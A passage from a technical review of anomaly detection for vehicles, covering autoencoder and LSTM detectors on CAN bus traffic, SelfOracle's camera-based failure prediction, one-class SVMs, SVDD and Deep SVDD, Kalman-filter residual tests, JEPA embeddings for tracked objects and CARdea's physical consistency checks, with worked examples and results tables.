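In SynCAN, enlarging the network from ten LSTM units per signal to 30 lowered the share of attacked messages flagged from 76.5% to 44.6% for drifts and from 90.5% to 63.0% for replays. Hanselmann and colleagues attribute the drop to overfitting and suggest a narrower bottleneck. The larger network may also have become better at reconstructing the attacks, and the published scores don't show which explanation is right. The real-car data showed no such drop.

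An alarm from CANet gives only a rough idea of which signal is false. In one SynCAN example, an attacker replayed old values of one signal, and reconstruction errors appeared in that signal and in two related signals that the attacker had not changed. A fourth, unrelated signal stayed normal. An engineer could narrow the search to the first three signals but would need more evidence to identify the false one.

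### An LSTM autoencoder for unfamiliar CAN attacks

*A Robust Multi-Stage Intrusion Detection System for In-Vehicle Network Security* (Althunayyan, Javed and Rana, 2024) describes a system in which a supervised classifier first checks for known attacks and an LSTM autoencoder then checks for new ones. The system caught 99.99% of the attacks it had not trained on, with an F1 above 0.95 and a false alarm rate of 0.016%. It takes up only 2.98 MB.

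The LSTM reads a single message in order, identifier first and then payload, and learns which payloads normally go with which identifier. Althunayyan and colleagues give the example of identifier 399, where five of the eight payload bytes are always zero. A random payload would almost certainly break this pattern, but a simple rule could detect that too. A genuine payload replayed at the wrong moment would look normal, because the autoencoder doesn't compare the message with earlier ones. CANet's results on replays therefore don't apply to this design.

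The car in the Car-Hacking dataset produces roughly 2,000 messages a second, so even the 0.016% false alarm rate means a false alarm about every three seconds.

### SelfOracle: can reconstruction error predict a crash?

The same idea works on camera images. *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Stocco, Weiss and colleagues, 2020) presents SelfOracle, a detector that monitors the front camera of a self-driving car. It is based on the assumption that the network steering the car becomes unreliable when the images no longer resemble its training data. SelfOracle requires only the images, not access to that network.

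Stocco and colleagues tested SelfOracle in a driving simulator with three tracks and three steering networks. They trained it on images from sunny laps, then gradually added darkness, rain, snow or fog and recorded when the car crashed or left the road. They considered this more realistic than an earlier test by other researchers, who trained on images of motorways and tested on images of city streets.

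SelfOracle's score is the mean squared difference between an image's pixels and those of its reconstruction, averaged over the last few frames so that one odd frame doesn't cause an alarm. To set the threshold, the researchers fitted a gamma distribution, a skewed curve for positive numbers, to the errors on normal images. They preferred a fitted curve because very large errors are too rare in normal data to count reliably. In their example, the curve has a shape parameter of 15 and a rate parameter of 392, which gives a mean error of 0.038. A threshold of about 0.056 then gives a false positive rate of 5%, and a threshold of about 0.065 gives 1%.

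The threshold came from a curve fitted to errors on the training images, so it could have been too low. On new sunny laps, however, the variational autoencoder's false positive rate was 4.6%, close to the intended 5%. Those laps were on the same tracks as the training data, so a new road would be a harder test.

The table compares four autoencoders and an LSTM at the 5% setting. Unlike the autoencoders, the LSTM predicts the current frame from earlier ones. An alarm counted as a success only if it came at least 50 frames, or more than four seconds, before the vehicle crashed or left the road.

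| Network | AUC | Failures foreseen | False positive rate, changed conditions | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variational autoencoder | 0.92 | 77% | 11.9% | 28% |
| Simple autoencoder, one hidden layer | 0.91 | 72% | 10.6% | 30% |
| Deep autoencoder, five layers | 0.91 | 56% | 6.1% | 30% |
| LSTM | 0.92 | 10% | 0.7% | 32% |
| Convolutional autoencoder | 0.86 | 4% | 0.5% | 19% |

The variational autoencoder predicted 405 of 526 failures. At the 1% setting, it predicted 56% of them, and its false positive rate on sunny laps fell to 0.2%. The simple autoencoder performed almost as well, despite having a single hidden layer.

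The LSTM's result depends heavily on the threshold. Its AUC is about as high as the variational autoencoder's, so it ranked dangerous windows above harmless ones about as well, but the fitted curve set its threshold so high that it missed 90% of failures. The convolutional autoencoder raised alarms on 2.2% of windows in sunny weather but on less than 1% in bad weather. This may be because fog and darkness remove detail, which makes an image easier to reconstruct and so lowers the score for this kind of anomaly.

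Only 28% of the variational autoencoder's alarms in changed conditions came before a failure. In the other cases, the weather had usually changed but the car stayed on the road. Performance hardly fell when Stocco and colleagues required alarms six seconds ahead of a failure, which they suggest may be because the tracks already contained a high and smoothly increasing level of bad weather. SelfOracle may therefore often have detected the bad weather rather than the approaching crash.

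Averaging over all the pixels also makes small objects hard to detect. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an unexpected object that covers 0.5% of the image and changes its pixels by 0.5 adds only 0.00125 to the score. In the example above, the gap between the mean error and the 5% threshold is about 14 times as large, so a distant pedestrian would be unlikely to trigger an alarm.

### What later tests of SelfOracle found

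Two of SelfOracle's developers later tested it on failures with other causes. In *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification*, Grewal, Tonella and Stocco (2024) used 265 failures in the same simulator, including some from badly trained steering networks driving in sunshine. They compared SelfOracle with a deep ensemble, a set of copies of the steering network, each trained from a different random starting point. The ensemble's anomaly score measures how much the copies disagree about how to steer. The table gives average results for alarms in windows one, two and three seconds before the failure.

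| Cause of failure | SelfOracle precision | SelfOracle recall | 50-network ensemble precision | 50-network ensemble recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme weather or darkness | 72% | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| Moderate rain, fog or snow | 44% | 84% | 91% | 90% |
| Badly trained steering network | 65% | 57% | 98% | 93% |

SelfOracle did well in extreme weather, which confirms the original finding. With faulty steering networks, its recall was 82% one second before the failure but only 41% three seconds before. This makes sense because the autoencoder measures how unusual the image is, and when a faulty network fails on an ordinary road, the image looks normal until the car starts to leave the road.

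*ThirdEye* (Stocco, Nunes and colleagues, 2022) had already tried to fix this problem by using the steering network's internals to map which parts of the image influence its decisions. Stocco, Nunes and colleagues reported that this method predicted 98% of failures up to three seconds ahead. In the comparison by Grewal and colleagues, it caught 95% of the failures caused by faulty networks, far more than SelfOracle. But across all causes of failure, only 24% of its alarms were correct, compared with 60% for SelfOracle.

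SelfOracle did much worse with a modern driving model and more realistic images. In *Drive the Thoughts*, Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026) retrained two of its autoencoders on about 126,000 camera frames from scenes that Nvidia had reconstructed from real drives. They tested whether the autoencoders flagged unsafe plans from Alpamayo 1.5, an open Nvidia model that writes down its reasoning and plans a path. Nine of 100 plans were unsafe. The simple autoencoder flagged three of these and raised 16 false alarms on the 91 safe plans. The variational autoencoder flagged none and raised three false alarms. On 15 more unsafe plans from hazardous or unusual scenes, the simple autoencoder flagged one and the variational autoencoder flagged two.

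Nine unsafe plans are too few for a precise estimate, but the direction of the result is clear. At least some of the unsafe plans could be detected, since a monitor that compared Alpamayo's written reasoning with its planned path flagged seven of the nine, with 18 false alarms in its best version. *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (2026) similarly found that the novelty of an image was almost no help in predicting whether a driving model's plan would be wrong. Reconstruction error is therefore better evidence that a scene is unfamiliar than that the car is about to make a mistake.

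### Contaminated training data and harmless novelty

An autoencoder needs no labelled anomalies, but someone still has to keep anomalies out of its training data. Suppose the GPS receiver in the two-speed example reports 0 whenever it loses its signal, and this affects 10% of the readings. The model hardly changes in this case, though. The best line through the origin tilts only slightly, and the reading (20, 0) still has a squared error of about 189, compared with 200 when the training data is clean.

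The threshold is a bigger problem if the held-out data contain the same fault. The largest 10% or so of the errors then come from faulty readings, so a threshold set above 99% of the held-out errors will also be above most of the errors from faulty readings, and the detector will miss about nine in ten of these faults. Checking the largest errors by hand before setting the threshold would reveal the problem. A larger non-linear autoencoder could also learn to reconstruct the faulty readings, and then their errors would no longer stand out.

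Even training data with no anomalies can leave out some normal conditions, so an autoencoder may flag harmless conditions it hasn't seen before, such as the first snowfall. Retraining on recent drives can reduce these false alarms. But if the recent data include a developing fault, the autoencoder may learn to reconstruct the fault too and fail to flag it.

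## How does a one-class SVM detect anomalies?

A one-class SVM scores each input by its similarity to selected training examples, without predicting or reconstructing anything. It flags inputs that fall outside its boundary around the normal data. Because no training speed exceeded 30, it can flag the speed reading (60, 60), which the two-speed autoencoder reconstructed perfectly.

### Separating the data from the origin

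The standard formulation comes from Schölkopf and colleagues (2001), in *Estimating the Support of a High-Dimensional Distribution*. A function Φ maps each of the *n* training windows *x*ᵢ to a point in a space with many more dimensions. Training then looks for a flat plane in that space with most of the points on one side and the origin on the other:

minimise ½‖*w*‖² − *ρ* + (1/(*νn*)) Σ *ξ*ᵢ

subject to *w* · Φ(*x*ᵢ) ≥ *ρ* − *ξ*ᵢ and *ξ*ᵢ ≥ 0 for every window

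Here *w* sets the direction of the plane, and its distance from the origin is *ρ*/‖*w*‖. The first two terms of the objective push the plane away from the origin and towards the data. The slack variable *ξ*ᵢ measures how far a window falls short of the plane, and it is 0 for a window on the correct side. The engineer chooses *ν*, between 0 and 1, which sets the price of slack. (It has nothing to do with the *ν* in van Wyk's Kalman filter test.)

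Wang and colleagues, who use this method on vehicle speeds and positions, print the last condition as *ξ*ᵢ ≤ 0. This must be a misprint, because the problem would then have no solution. If *w* is 0 and both *ρ* and every *ξ*ᵢ equal −*M*, all the conditions hold and the objective is *M*(1 − 1/*ν*), which falls without limit as *M* grows.

Nobody has to calculate Φ, because the solution depends only on dot products between pairs of points, and a kernel function gives these directly. The usual choice is the Gaussian kernel:

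*k*(*x*, *y*) = exp(−‖*x* − *y*‖² / 2*h*²)

It equals 1 for identical inputs and falls towards 0 as they move apart. It is 0.61 at a distance of one width *h* and 0.01 at three widths.

### Support vectors and the meaning of ν

In practice, software usually solves an equivalent problem, the dual, which has one weight *α*ᵢ for each training window:

minimise ½ Σᵢ Σⱼ *α*ᵢ *α*ⱼ *k*(*x*ᵢ, *x*ⱼ)

subject to 0 ≤ *α*ᵢ ≤ 1/(*νn*) and Σ *α*ᵢ = 1

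The weights define a similarity *g*(*x*) = Σ *α*ᵢ *k*(*x*ᵢ, *x*) for any new window *x*. The detector raises an alarm if the anomaly score, *ρ* − *g*(*x*), is above 0. Training windows with a positive weight are the support vectors. The rest don't affect the score, so the detector doesn't need to store them.

Both versions of the problem are convex, so any local minimum is also the best solution overall. Training with the same data and settings therefore gives the same boundary each time. A neural network's result usually also depends on its random starting weights.

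Suppose there are 2,000 training windows and *ν* is 0.05, so that *νn* = 100 and no weight can exceed 0.01. A training window outside the boundary always has the maximum weight. The weights add up to 1, so at most 100 windows can be outside. At least 100 windows must have nonzero weight, because fewer than 100 weights of at most 0.01 can't add up to 1. In general, *ν* is an upper bound on the share of training windows outside the boundary and a lower bound on the share that are support vectors.

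This lets the engineer control how much of the training data to treat as outliers, which helps if the data contains a few faulty readings. But *ν* must be large enough. In the earlier example of a GPS receiver that reports 0 in 10% of the training readings, a *ν* of 0.05 would leave at least half of the faulty readings inside the boundary.

A larger *ν* causes more false alarms, because the share of new normal windows outside the boundary tends to be close to *ν*. The engineer can avoid this by using *g*(*x*) only as a score and choosing a lower threshold from held-out normal data.

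### The case ν = 1, worked by hand

If *ν* is 1, no weight can exceed 1/*n*, and *n* weights that add up to 1 must then all equal 1/*n*. The similarity becomes a plain average:

*g*(*x*) = (1/*n*) Σ *k*(*x*ᵢ, *x*)

Apart from a constant factor, this is a kernel density estimate, also called a Parzen window estimate. It places a small bell curve on every training reading and averages the curves, so *g* is high where training readings are common.

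Suppose the training data are three speeds, 19, 20 and 21 metres per second, and the kernel width is 1. For a new reading of 20, the three kernel values are 0.61, 1 and 0.61, which average 0.74. For a reading of 19, the average is (1 + 0.61 + 0.14)/3 = 0.58. For a reading of 23, the values are 0.0003, 0.011 and 0.135, which average only 0.05.

Training doesn't give a useful *ρ* in this case, because the bound allows every training reading to be an outlier. The engineer has to choose the threshold instead. A threshold of 0.5 would accept all three training speeds and flag a speed of 23.

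With a smaller *ν*, most of the weights are usually 0, and the rest belong mainly to readings near the edge of the data. The score is then no longer a true density estimate, but it still depends on how close a reading is to the training examples. Muñoz and Moguerza describe a strong relation between one-class SVMs and kernel density estimators, and cite numerical results in which the two performed about equally well.

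### How the kernel width changes the boundary

The same calculation works for pairs of wheel and GPS speeds. Suppose the training data are the 31 pairs (0, 0), (1, 1) and so on up to (30, 30), with equal weights. The table gives the similarity *g* for three kernel widths, in metres per second.

| Reading | Width 0.1 | Width 2 | Width 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (20, 20), in the training data | 0.032 | 0.114 | 0.990 |
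| (0, 0), lowest value in the training data | 0.032 | 0.073 | 0.970 |
| (20.5, 20.5), normal but new | 0.000 | 0.114 | 0.989 |
| (20, 10), sensors disagree | 0.000 | 0.0002 | 0.990 |
| (60, 60), both far too high | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.813 |

If the threshold in each column is just below the lowest training value, a detector with a width of 2 accepts the normal readings and flags both anomalies. At 0.1, the region it accepts splits into 31 separate pieces, so it also flags the harmless (20.5, 20.5). At 100, the kernel hardly distinguishes between readings within the normal range. The detector still flags (60, 60), but it accepts (20, 10) because that reading scores the same as (20, 20).

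With a well-chosen width, the one-class SVM therefore detects the kind of anomaly that the autoencoder misses, but it still can't distinguish a fault from a harmless situation that is missing from the training data. For example, on the car's first trip at 33 metres per second, the reading (33, 33) has a similarity of 0.004 at a width of 2. This is below the threshold of 0.073, so the detector flags the reading even though nothing is wrong.

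As with the size of an autoencoder's code, the width is hard to choose because normal data alone don't show how many anomalies a setting would miss. One workaround is to scatter artificial outliers evenly around the normal data and pick the width that rejects the most of them while still accepting held-out normal readings. The signals' units also affect the distances between readings. If one signal is engine speed in revolutions per minute and another is vehicle speed in metres per second, ordinary changes in engine speed will dominate every distance, so engineers usually standardise the signals first.

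### Support vector data description and Deep SVDD

Support vector data description (SVDD) fits a sphere around the data instead of separating them from the origin with a plane. It looks for a centre *a* and the smallest radius *R* that leave most of the points inside:

minimise *R*² + *C* Σ *ξ*ᵢ

subject to ‖Φ(*x*ᵢ) − *a*‖² ≤ *R*² + *ξ*ᵢ and *ξ*ᵢ ≥ 0 for every window

The constant *C* sets the penalty for leaving a window outside the boundary. Without a kernel, the boundary is an ordinary circle or sphere. For the 31 pairs of speeds, the smallest circle is centred at (15, 15) with a radius of 21.2. The reading (60, 60) is well outside, but (20, 10) is only 7.1 from the centre, so the detector misses it. *One-class Classification*, a summary of the method from Delft University of Technology, describes how a Gaussian kernel makes the sphere more flexible, with solutions that range from a Parzen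 density estimate to the original sphere.

With a Gaussian kernel and *C* = 1/(*νn*), SVDD and the one-class SVM give the same boundary. The centre of the SVDD sphere is a weighted average of the training points, so the squared distance from it to a new point *x* is 1 − 2*g*(*x*) plus a constant. Points far from the centre are therefore those with a low similarity *g*(*x*).

Deep SVDD, which Lukas Ruff and colleagues introduced in 2018, replaces the kernel with a neural network *φ* that learns its own features. Training adjusts the network's weights *W* to bring the outputs for normal data close to a fixed centre *c*:

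minimise (1/*n*) Σ ‖*φ*(*x*ᵢ; *W*) − *c*‖² + (*λ*/2)‖*W*‖²

The second term, with a small constant *λ*, discourages large weights. The anomaly score is the squared distance ‖*φ*(*x*; *W*) − *c*‖².

The network could achieve an almost perfect loss on the normal data by giving the output *c* for every input, but every anomaly would then score 0. To make this harder, the designer removes the learned offsets from the layers, so that the network can't use them to produce the same output for every input. The designer also fixes *c* before training, usually at the average output of the untrained network.

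Deep SVDD can train on large datasets in small batches, and its layers can be convolutional or recurrent. But unlike a one-class SVM, it has a non-convex training objective, so the result can vary from run to run.

### One-class SVMs on the errors of a Kalman filter

Wang and colleagues apply one-class SVMs to the prediction errors of a Kalman filter. Their filter estimates a car's position and speed, and it predicts how the car will move using a formula for how drivers follow the vehicle ahead, the Intelligent Driver Model:

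acceleration = *a* [1 − (*v*/*v*₀)⁴ − (*s*\*/*s*)²], where *s*\* = *s*₀ + *vT* + *v*Δ*v* / (2√(*ab*))

Here *v* is the car's speed, *s* is the gap to the car in front, and Δ*v* is how fast the gap is closing. The other letters are fixed settings. Wang and colleagues use a maximum acceleration *a* of 1 m/s², a comfortable braking rate *b* of 1.5 m/s², a desired speed *v*₀ of 33.75 m/s, a minimum gap *s*₀ of 2 m and a time gap *T* of 1 s.

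If both cars are travelling at 20 m/s with a gap of 30 m, the formula gives a gentle acceleration of 0.34 m/s². If the car in front is travelling at only 15 m/s, with the same gap and the following car still at 20 m/s, the formula gives braking at 3.5 m/s². A sudden fall in the following car's speed is therefore suspicious in the first situation but expected in the second.

At each time step, the detector subtracts the predicted position and speed from the measured ones and scales the two errors by their expected spread. The standard chi-squared test raises an alarm if the scaled errors fall outside a circle centred on (0, 0). The one-class SVM instead learns a region from normal errors, so the region can have a different shape or centre. After an alarm, the filter replaces the suspect measurement with its prediction.

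The full system has four SVMs with different values of *ν* and switches between them according to the average size of recent errors. Wang and colleagues want a large *ν* when recent errors are small, to give a tight boundary, and a small *ν* when they are large, to avoid discarding readings that may be genuine. Their formula for the switch reverses this order, probably by mistake. Even with the intended order, a lasting bias raises the average error, so the detector may become less sensitive during the anomaly it should flag.

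The table gives the AUC for each size of anomaly *c* and for each delay in the information about the car in front.

| *c* | Delay | Chi-squared test alone | Chi-squared test with car-following model | One-class SVM with car-following model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 0.906 | 0.972 | 0.981 |
| 1 | 0.5 s | 0.902 | 0.970 | 0.979 |
| 1 | 1.5 s | 0.894 | 0.970 | 0.978 |
| 0.1 | none | 0.776 | 0.945 | 0.947 |
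| 0.1 | 0.5 s | 0.764 | 0.940 | 0.945 |
| 0.1 | 1.5 s | 0.768 | 0.920 | 0.929 |
| 0.05 | none | 0.729 | 0.923 | 0.936 |
| 0.05 | 0.5 s | 0.726 | 0.912 | 0.926 |
| 0.05 | 1.5 s | 0.721 | 0.888 | 0.894 |

Most of the gain in AUC came from the car-following model. For the subtlest anomalies without delay, adding this model raised the AUC by 0.193, and replacing the chi-squared test with SVMs raised it by another 0.013. Across all nine settings, the gains were 0.07 to 0.19 from the car-following model and 0.002 to 0.014 from the SVMs. Wang and colleagues didn't test the SVMs without the car-following model, so the results don't show whether the SVMs would help more when the predictions are worse.

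The model would probably help less with real cars than in the simulation, where the following car moves according to the same Intelligent Driver Model that the filter uses to make predictions, apart from a little random noise. A real driver or cruise control would depart from the formula more often, and the researchers acknowledge that this mismatch could cause new problems. They also assume that the data about the car in front are correct. An attacker who altered both cars' data consistently could avoid detection, but would need to know the motion model and how the detector's threshold changes.

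The SVMs' small advantage is also uncertain, because Wang and colleagues drew the curves behind the AUCs differently for the two methods. They varied the cutoffs for switching between the four SVMs, but for the chi-squared test they varied the alarm threshold itself. They also give a single AUC for each setting and don't measure how much it would vary between repeated tests. The experiment does show that a one-class SVM can work with very little training data, since 4,000 pairs of errors from 400 seconds of driving were enough to match or slightly beat the chi-squared test.

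### Why delay weakens the chi-squared test

Wang and colleagues chose SVMs because the delay in their model stops the filter's errors from centring on zero while the car accelerates. The filter needs the car's current speed to predict its next position, but the model uses the speed from *τ* seconds earlier and ignores any change since then. If the car accelerates at 1 m/s² and *τ* is 0.5 seconds, this speed is 0.5 m/s too low, and the predicted position falls 5 cm short after a tenth of a second. The filter makes a similar error at every step until the car stops accelerating.

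The chi-squared test assumes that errors centre on 0. Suppose scaled errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the test raises an alarm when an error is more than 2.5 from 0. If the errors centre on 0, the false positive rate is 1.2%. If they centre on −1, it rises to 6.7%, because normal errors need to fall only 1.5 standard deviations below their centre to cause an alarm. The test also becomes less sensitive to unusually high errors, which must be 3.5 standard deviations above the centre to be flagged. A one-class SVM can avoid both problems by learning a region around −1.

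If this were the main reason for the SVMs' advantage, the advantage should grow with the delay. The AUC results are mixed. The advantage grows from 0.002 to 0.009 at *c* = 0.1, stays at about 0.008 at *c* = 1, and shrinks from 0.013 to 0.006 at *c* = 0.05.

The same researchers later corrected the shift in the filter and kept the chi-squared test. In *Anomaly Detection in Connected and Automated Vehicles using an Augmented State Formulation* (Wang, Masoud and Khojandi, 2020), they added the change in speed during the delay as a third quantity for the filter to estimate. On data without anomalies, the old filter's mean position error was −0.003 with no delay, −0.146 with a delay of 0.5 seconds and −0.436 with a delay of 1.5 seconds. The new filter reduced the errors at those two delays to −0.033 and −0.097.

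At *c* = 0.1 and a delay of 1.5 seconds, this raised the chi-squared test's average AUC over 20 runs from 0.576 to 0.731. Without delay, it lowered the AUC slightly, from 0.871 to 0.867, because there was nothing to correct. The old filter's 0.576 is far below the 0.920 in the earlier experiment for the same delay and *c*, but that experiment's filter kept re-estimating its noise levels, so the two sets of AUCs are not comparable. Neither experiment tests the SVMs against the corrected filter. But the result suggests that when an engineer knows why the errors are off-centre, fixing the prediction may be a good alternative to learning a new boundary.

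### One-class SVMs on CAN traffic

The method has done much worse on the CAN bus. Guidry, Sohrab and colleagues (2023), in *One-Class Classification for Intrusion Detection on Vehicular Networks*, tested it on a Nissan Leaf and a Chevrolet Volt, each with two buses. They ignored the payloads and calculated three features for every identifier: how often it appeared, the average interval between its messages, and the standard deviation of its transmission times. The attacks were floods of messages with random identifiers, floods with the identifier 0, and replays of recorded messages.

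Their measure is the G-mean, the square root of the product of recall and the share of normal windows that the detector does not flag. The table gives the results for the non-linear versions of two methods on all the attacks combined.

| Bus | One-class SVM | SVDD |
|---|---|---|
| Leaf, electric drive | 0.61 | 0.84 |
| Leaf, primary | 0.24 | 0.85 |
| Volt, electric drive | 0.64 | 0.82 |
| Volt, primary | 0.22 | 0.84 |

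A G-mean of 0.24 is very poor, since a detector with that score and no false alarms would catch only 6% of attacks. The one-class SVM was the worst method that Guidry and colleagues tried.

These results are weak evidence about the one-class SVM in general, because the two columns should be identical with a Gaussian kernel and matching settings. The gap must come from different kernels or tuning, and Guidry and colleagues specify neither. The gap does show how badly the method can fail with unsuitable settings.

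On two of the buses, the linear one-class SVM scored 0.00 on floods of messages with identifier 0. This may be because it flags only points on the origin's side of the plane. A flood delays genuine messages and so lengthens the intervals between them, which can move the features farther from the origin than those of normal traffic, into the region the SVM treats as normal. SVDD, which flags points that are too far from the centre in any direction, scored at least 0.92 on these floods.

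Subspace SVDD, which learns to project the features into fewer dimensions while it fits the sphere, helped most with replays. Its linear variants scored between 0.91 and 0.99 on them, compared with 0.64 to 0.73 for linear SVDD. The choice of features therefore mattered even among methods that fit the same kind of boundary.

A one-class SVM can take too long to train on individual messages. In *can-train-and-test*, Lampe and Meng (2023) gave each of 18 methods one processor, 16 GB of memory and up to six days. The one-class SVM didn't finish training on about 10.7 million messages, so it has no score. It also ran out of time on a second set of 9.5 million.

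The dual problem involves a kernel value for every pair of training examples. For 2,000 windows, that means 4 million values, which fit in 32 MB. For 10.7 million messages, it means about 10¹⁴ values, which take up roughly 900 TB. Software can avoid storing them all at once, but the computing time still grows at least with the square of the number of examples.

The trained SVM would also be slow to run. With *ν* = 0.05, at least 530,000 of the messages would be support vectors, and checking 2,000 new messages a second would take more than a billion kernel calculations a second. An engineer could train on a small sample instead, at the risk of leaving out rare but normal messages.

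Lampe and Meng doubt that the one-class SVM would have done well even with more time, because two ordinary SVMs did badly in the same test. This is weak evidence, since the ordinary SVMs were supervised classifiers trained on labelled attacks.

### Why the features matter so much

Wang and colleagues used a physical model to make their SVMs' two inputs informative. One-class SVMs have more trouble with raw windows, because distances become less useful as the number of readings grows. Suppose a window holds 200 standardised readings that vary independently. The average squared distance from a normal window to the training windows is about 400, and this average varies by about 20 from one normal window to the next. A spike of five standard deviations in one reading would be an obvious anomaly if that reading were examined alone, but it adds only about 25 to the average squared distance, so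 the window hardly stands out.

People therefore usually choose a few features by hand. *Temporal transformer CAN encoder with federated lightweight heads for anomaly detection* notes this about earlier work with one-class SVMs and isolation forests. The detector can find only the anomalies that change those features. For example, a masquerade attack that kept the original timing would not change Guidry and colleagues' timing features.

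A one-class SVM also has no memory. If its input is a single pair of speeds, it can't detect a sensor that has frozen at a plausible value. Giving it a window of readings adds the earlier values, but the kernel treats each position in the window as a separate feature, so it doesn't match an event to the same event at a different time. The windows (20, 27, 20, 20, 20) and (20, 20, 27, 20, 20) contain the same brief rise one step apart. The distance between them is 9.9, while each is only 7 from a window of constant 20s. The training data would therefore need examples of a normal event at nearly every position in the window, whereas a convolutional filter responds to the same pattern wherever it occurs.

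## Does it help to combine methods or add a physical model?

Combining methods helps most when the added part brings information the detector lacked. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, for instance, adding a model of the car in front raised the AUC far more than replacing the chi-squared test with one-class SVMs did. Researchers usually combine methods by either feeding a neural network's output to a one-class method or pairing a learned detector with a physical check, such as whether a car's reported speed matches its change in position.

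### Letting a network choose the features

A one-class SVM has trouble with a raw window of 200 readings because one bad reading hardly changes the distances between windows. A network can summarise the window in about ten numbers that reflect the order of the readings. The network may respond badly to inputs far outside its training data, but a one-class SVM fitted to the summaries of normal windows can flag those inputs.

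The two-speed autoencoder shows both the benefit and the risk of training a one-class SVM on an autoencoder's codes. Its code is the average of the wheel speed and the GPS speed, and no training speed exceeded 30 metres per second. The SVM would flag (60, 60), even though the reconstruction error is 0, because a code of 60 is far from all the others. But it would accept (20, 10), whose code is an ordinary 15. Averaging removes the difference between the two speeds, which was the only sign of the fault, so no boundary on the codes alone can separate this reading from a normal one. Adding the reconstruction error as a second feature solves the problem here, since (20, 10) has an error of 50 and normal readings have errors close to 0.

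LATTE, a CAN detector that Kukkala, Thiruloga and Pasricha introduced in 2021, combines an LSTM with a one-class SVM. The LSTM, which has an attention mechanism, learns to predict the next signal values in normal traffic, and the SVM learns a boundary around the prediction errors. This boundary can cover several signals at once. Suppose a message contains the speeds of the two front wheels. When the driver brakes suddenly, both speeds might fall 0.4 km/h below the prediction. If one is 0.4 km/h below its prediction and the other 0.4 km/h above, something is probably wrong, but separate thresholds of 0.5 km/h would accept both cases. The SVM can't correct the LSTM's predictions, so if they follow a slow drift, the errors stay small and inside the boundary.

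Another detector, from 2025, combines support vector data description with a graph transformer, a network that treats its inputs as linked points and learns how much each point should influence the others.

The network may not need training. Le, Manhardt and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Learning for Detection of Rare Driving Scenarios*, used 50 networks with random weights to transform their data and ran a small isolation forest on each version. An ordinary isolation forest splits the data on one feature at a time, so it can take many splits to isolate an anomaly whose features are unusual only in combination. A random network mixes the features, so a single split may isolate the anomaly in some of the 50 versions.

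The data came from 100 hours of test drives on European roads, cut into six-second windows. One of the main features was the relative speed range, which is the change in speed divided by the highest speed. Braking from 200 to 180 km/h gives 0.1, and braking from 30 to 10 km/h gives 0.67, which reflects how unusual each event is. The feature doesn't depend on how fast the speed changes, so a drop from 200 to 180 km/h gives 0.1 even if it takes a tenth of a second instead of six seconds, and a drop that fast would be a sensor fault.

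Le and colleagues had no labelled anomalies, so they wrote rules to select some, such as heavy rain on a dry road. These rules use the same features as the detector. A high score therefore shows that the detector's results match the rules, which is weaker evidence than finding anomalies that the rules don't cover.

### Learned features for tracked objects

A better test compares the same detectors with and without the network. *Online Monitoring Framework for Automotive Time Series Data using JEPA Embeddings* (Fertig, Chandra Sekaran and colleagues, 2026) did this for the tracks of road users around a car. It used nuScenes, a public dataset of 1,000 real 20-second driving scenes. Tracking software turned the lidar data into 18,253 tracks for training and 3,841 for testing. Each track has at least eight readings of an object's position, speed and direction, taken twice a second.

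JEPA (joint embedding predictive architecture) is a training task that needs no labels. The program blanks out four readings in a track, and a transformer predicts a description of them from the rest. Each description, called an embedding, is a list of 32 numbers that a second transformer computes from the complete track. The second transformer's weights are a running average of the first one's, which helps stop the pair from producing the same output for every track. Because the network predicts a description instead of the exact readings, it can learn to ignore irrelevant detail.

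After training, the system keeps only the largest value of each of the 32 entries over the whole track. This gives the detector a list of fixed length, but it can hide an anomaly. For example, if an entry has the values 1, 3 and 2 over three readings and a fault changes the 2 to 0, the maximum is still 3.

Fertig and colleagues created anomalies by adding about 5 metres per second to one speed reading in a track. They tested three standard detectors on equal numbers of normal and altered tracks. The local outlier factor compares how crowded the data are around a point with how crowded they are around its neighbours. Angle-based outlier detection identifies points far outside the data, from which all the other points lie in much the same direction. A Gaussian mixture describes the normal data as a sum of several bell curves.

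| Detector | AUC, raw tracks | AUC, embeddings | Recall at 1% false positives, raw tracks | Recall at 1% false positives, embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local outlier factor | 0.521 | 0.861 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Angle-based | 0.594 | 0.877 | 1.0% | 23.4% |
| Gaussian mixture | 0.698 | 0.791 | 14.8% | 11.4% |

The embeddings clearly helped. The first two detectors were little better than chance on the raw tracks, probably because an error of 5 in one number is small compared with the differences in position between normal tracks. The Gaussian mixture is a fairer baseline, and the best result with embeddings is still 0.18 above the mixture's score of 0.698 without them. But at a false positive rate of 1%, the mixture caught slightly fewer anomalies with embeddings than without, so the same features don't suit every detector.

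The dataset has more than 20 tracks per scene, so a false positive rate of 1% would mean a false alarm roughly every minute and a half of driving. Fertig and colleagues intend the alarms for later analysis by the manufacturer, so false ones would cost money but wouldn't make the car brake.

The experiment did not include a physical check for comparison, though one might have done well. If the recorded speed is wrong but the positions are right, the recorded speed will not match the speed calculated from the positions. With positions every half second, an error of 30 cm at each end shifts the calculated speed by at most 1.2 m/s, and braking at 4 m/s² adds a difference of about 1 m/s. A speed error of 5 m/s would therefore stand out, provided that the tracker's positions are accurate to within 30 cm.

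### CARdea: a physical check with a classifier for doubtful cases

Pesé, Tabaddor and colleagues (2026), in *CARdea*, apply this kind of check to basic safety messages, which arrive every 0.1 seconds. Their detector tests three relations:

- The previous position and velocity should predict the new position.
- The distance between two positions, divided by 0.1 seconds, should match the reported speed.
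- The change in speed, divided by 0.1 seconds, should match the reported acceleration.

If a car moves 2 metres between messages but reports a speed of 25 metres per second, the second relation gives a speed of 20, a mismatch of 5. Over such short intervals, a position error of only 10 cm changes the calculated speed by 1 metre per second, so CARdea also smooths the readings to reduce measurement noise.

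The detector groups each sender's messages into frames of ten and counts how many break a relation. With the published thresholds, a frame counts as normal only if no message breaks a relation. It counts as anomalous if at least nine break the speed or acceleration relation, or if all ten break the position relation. All other frames go to a random forest, a set of decision trees that vote, which can run on a roadside computer or a remote server. The forest is supervised, and Pesé and colleagues also used simulated attacks to set the physical check's thresholds, so neither part is one-class.

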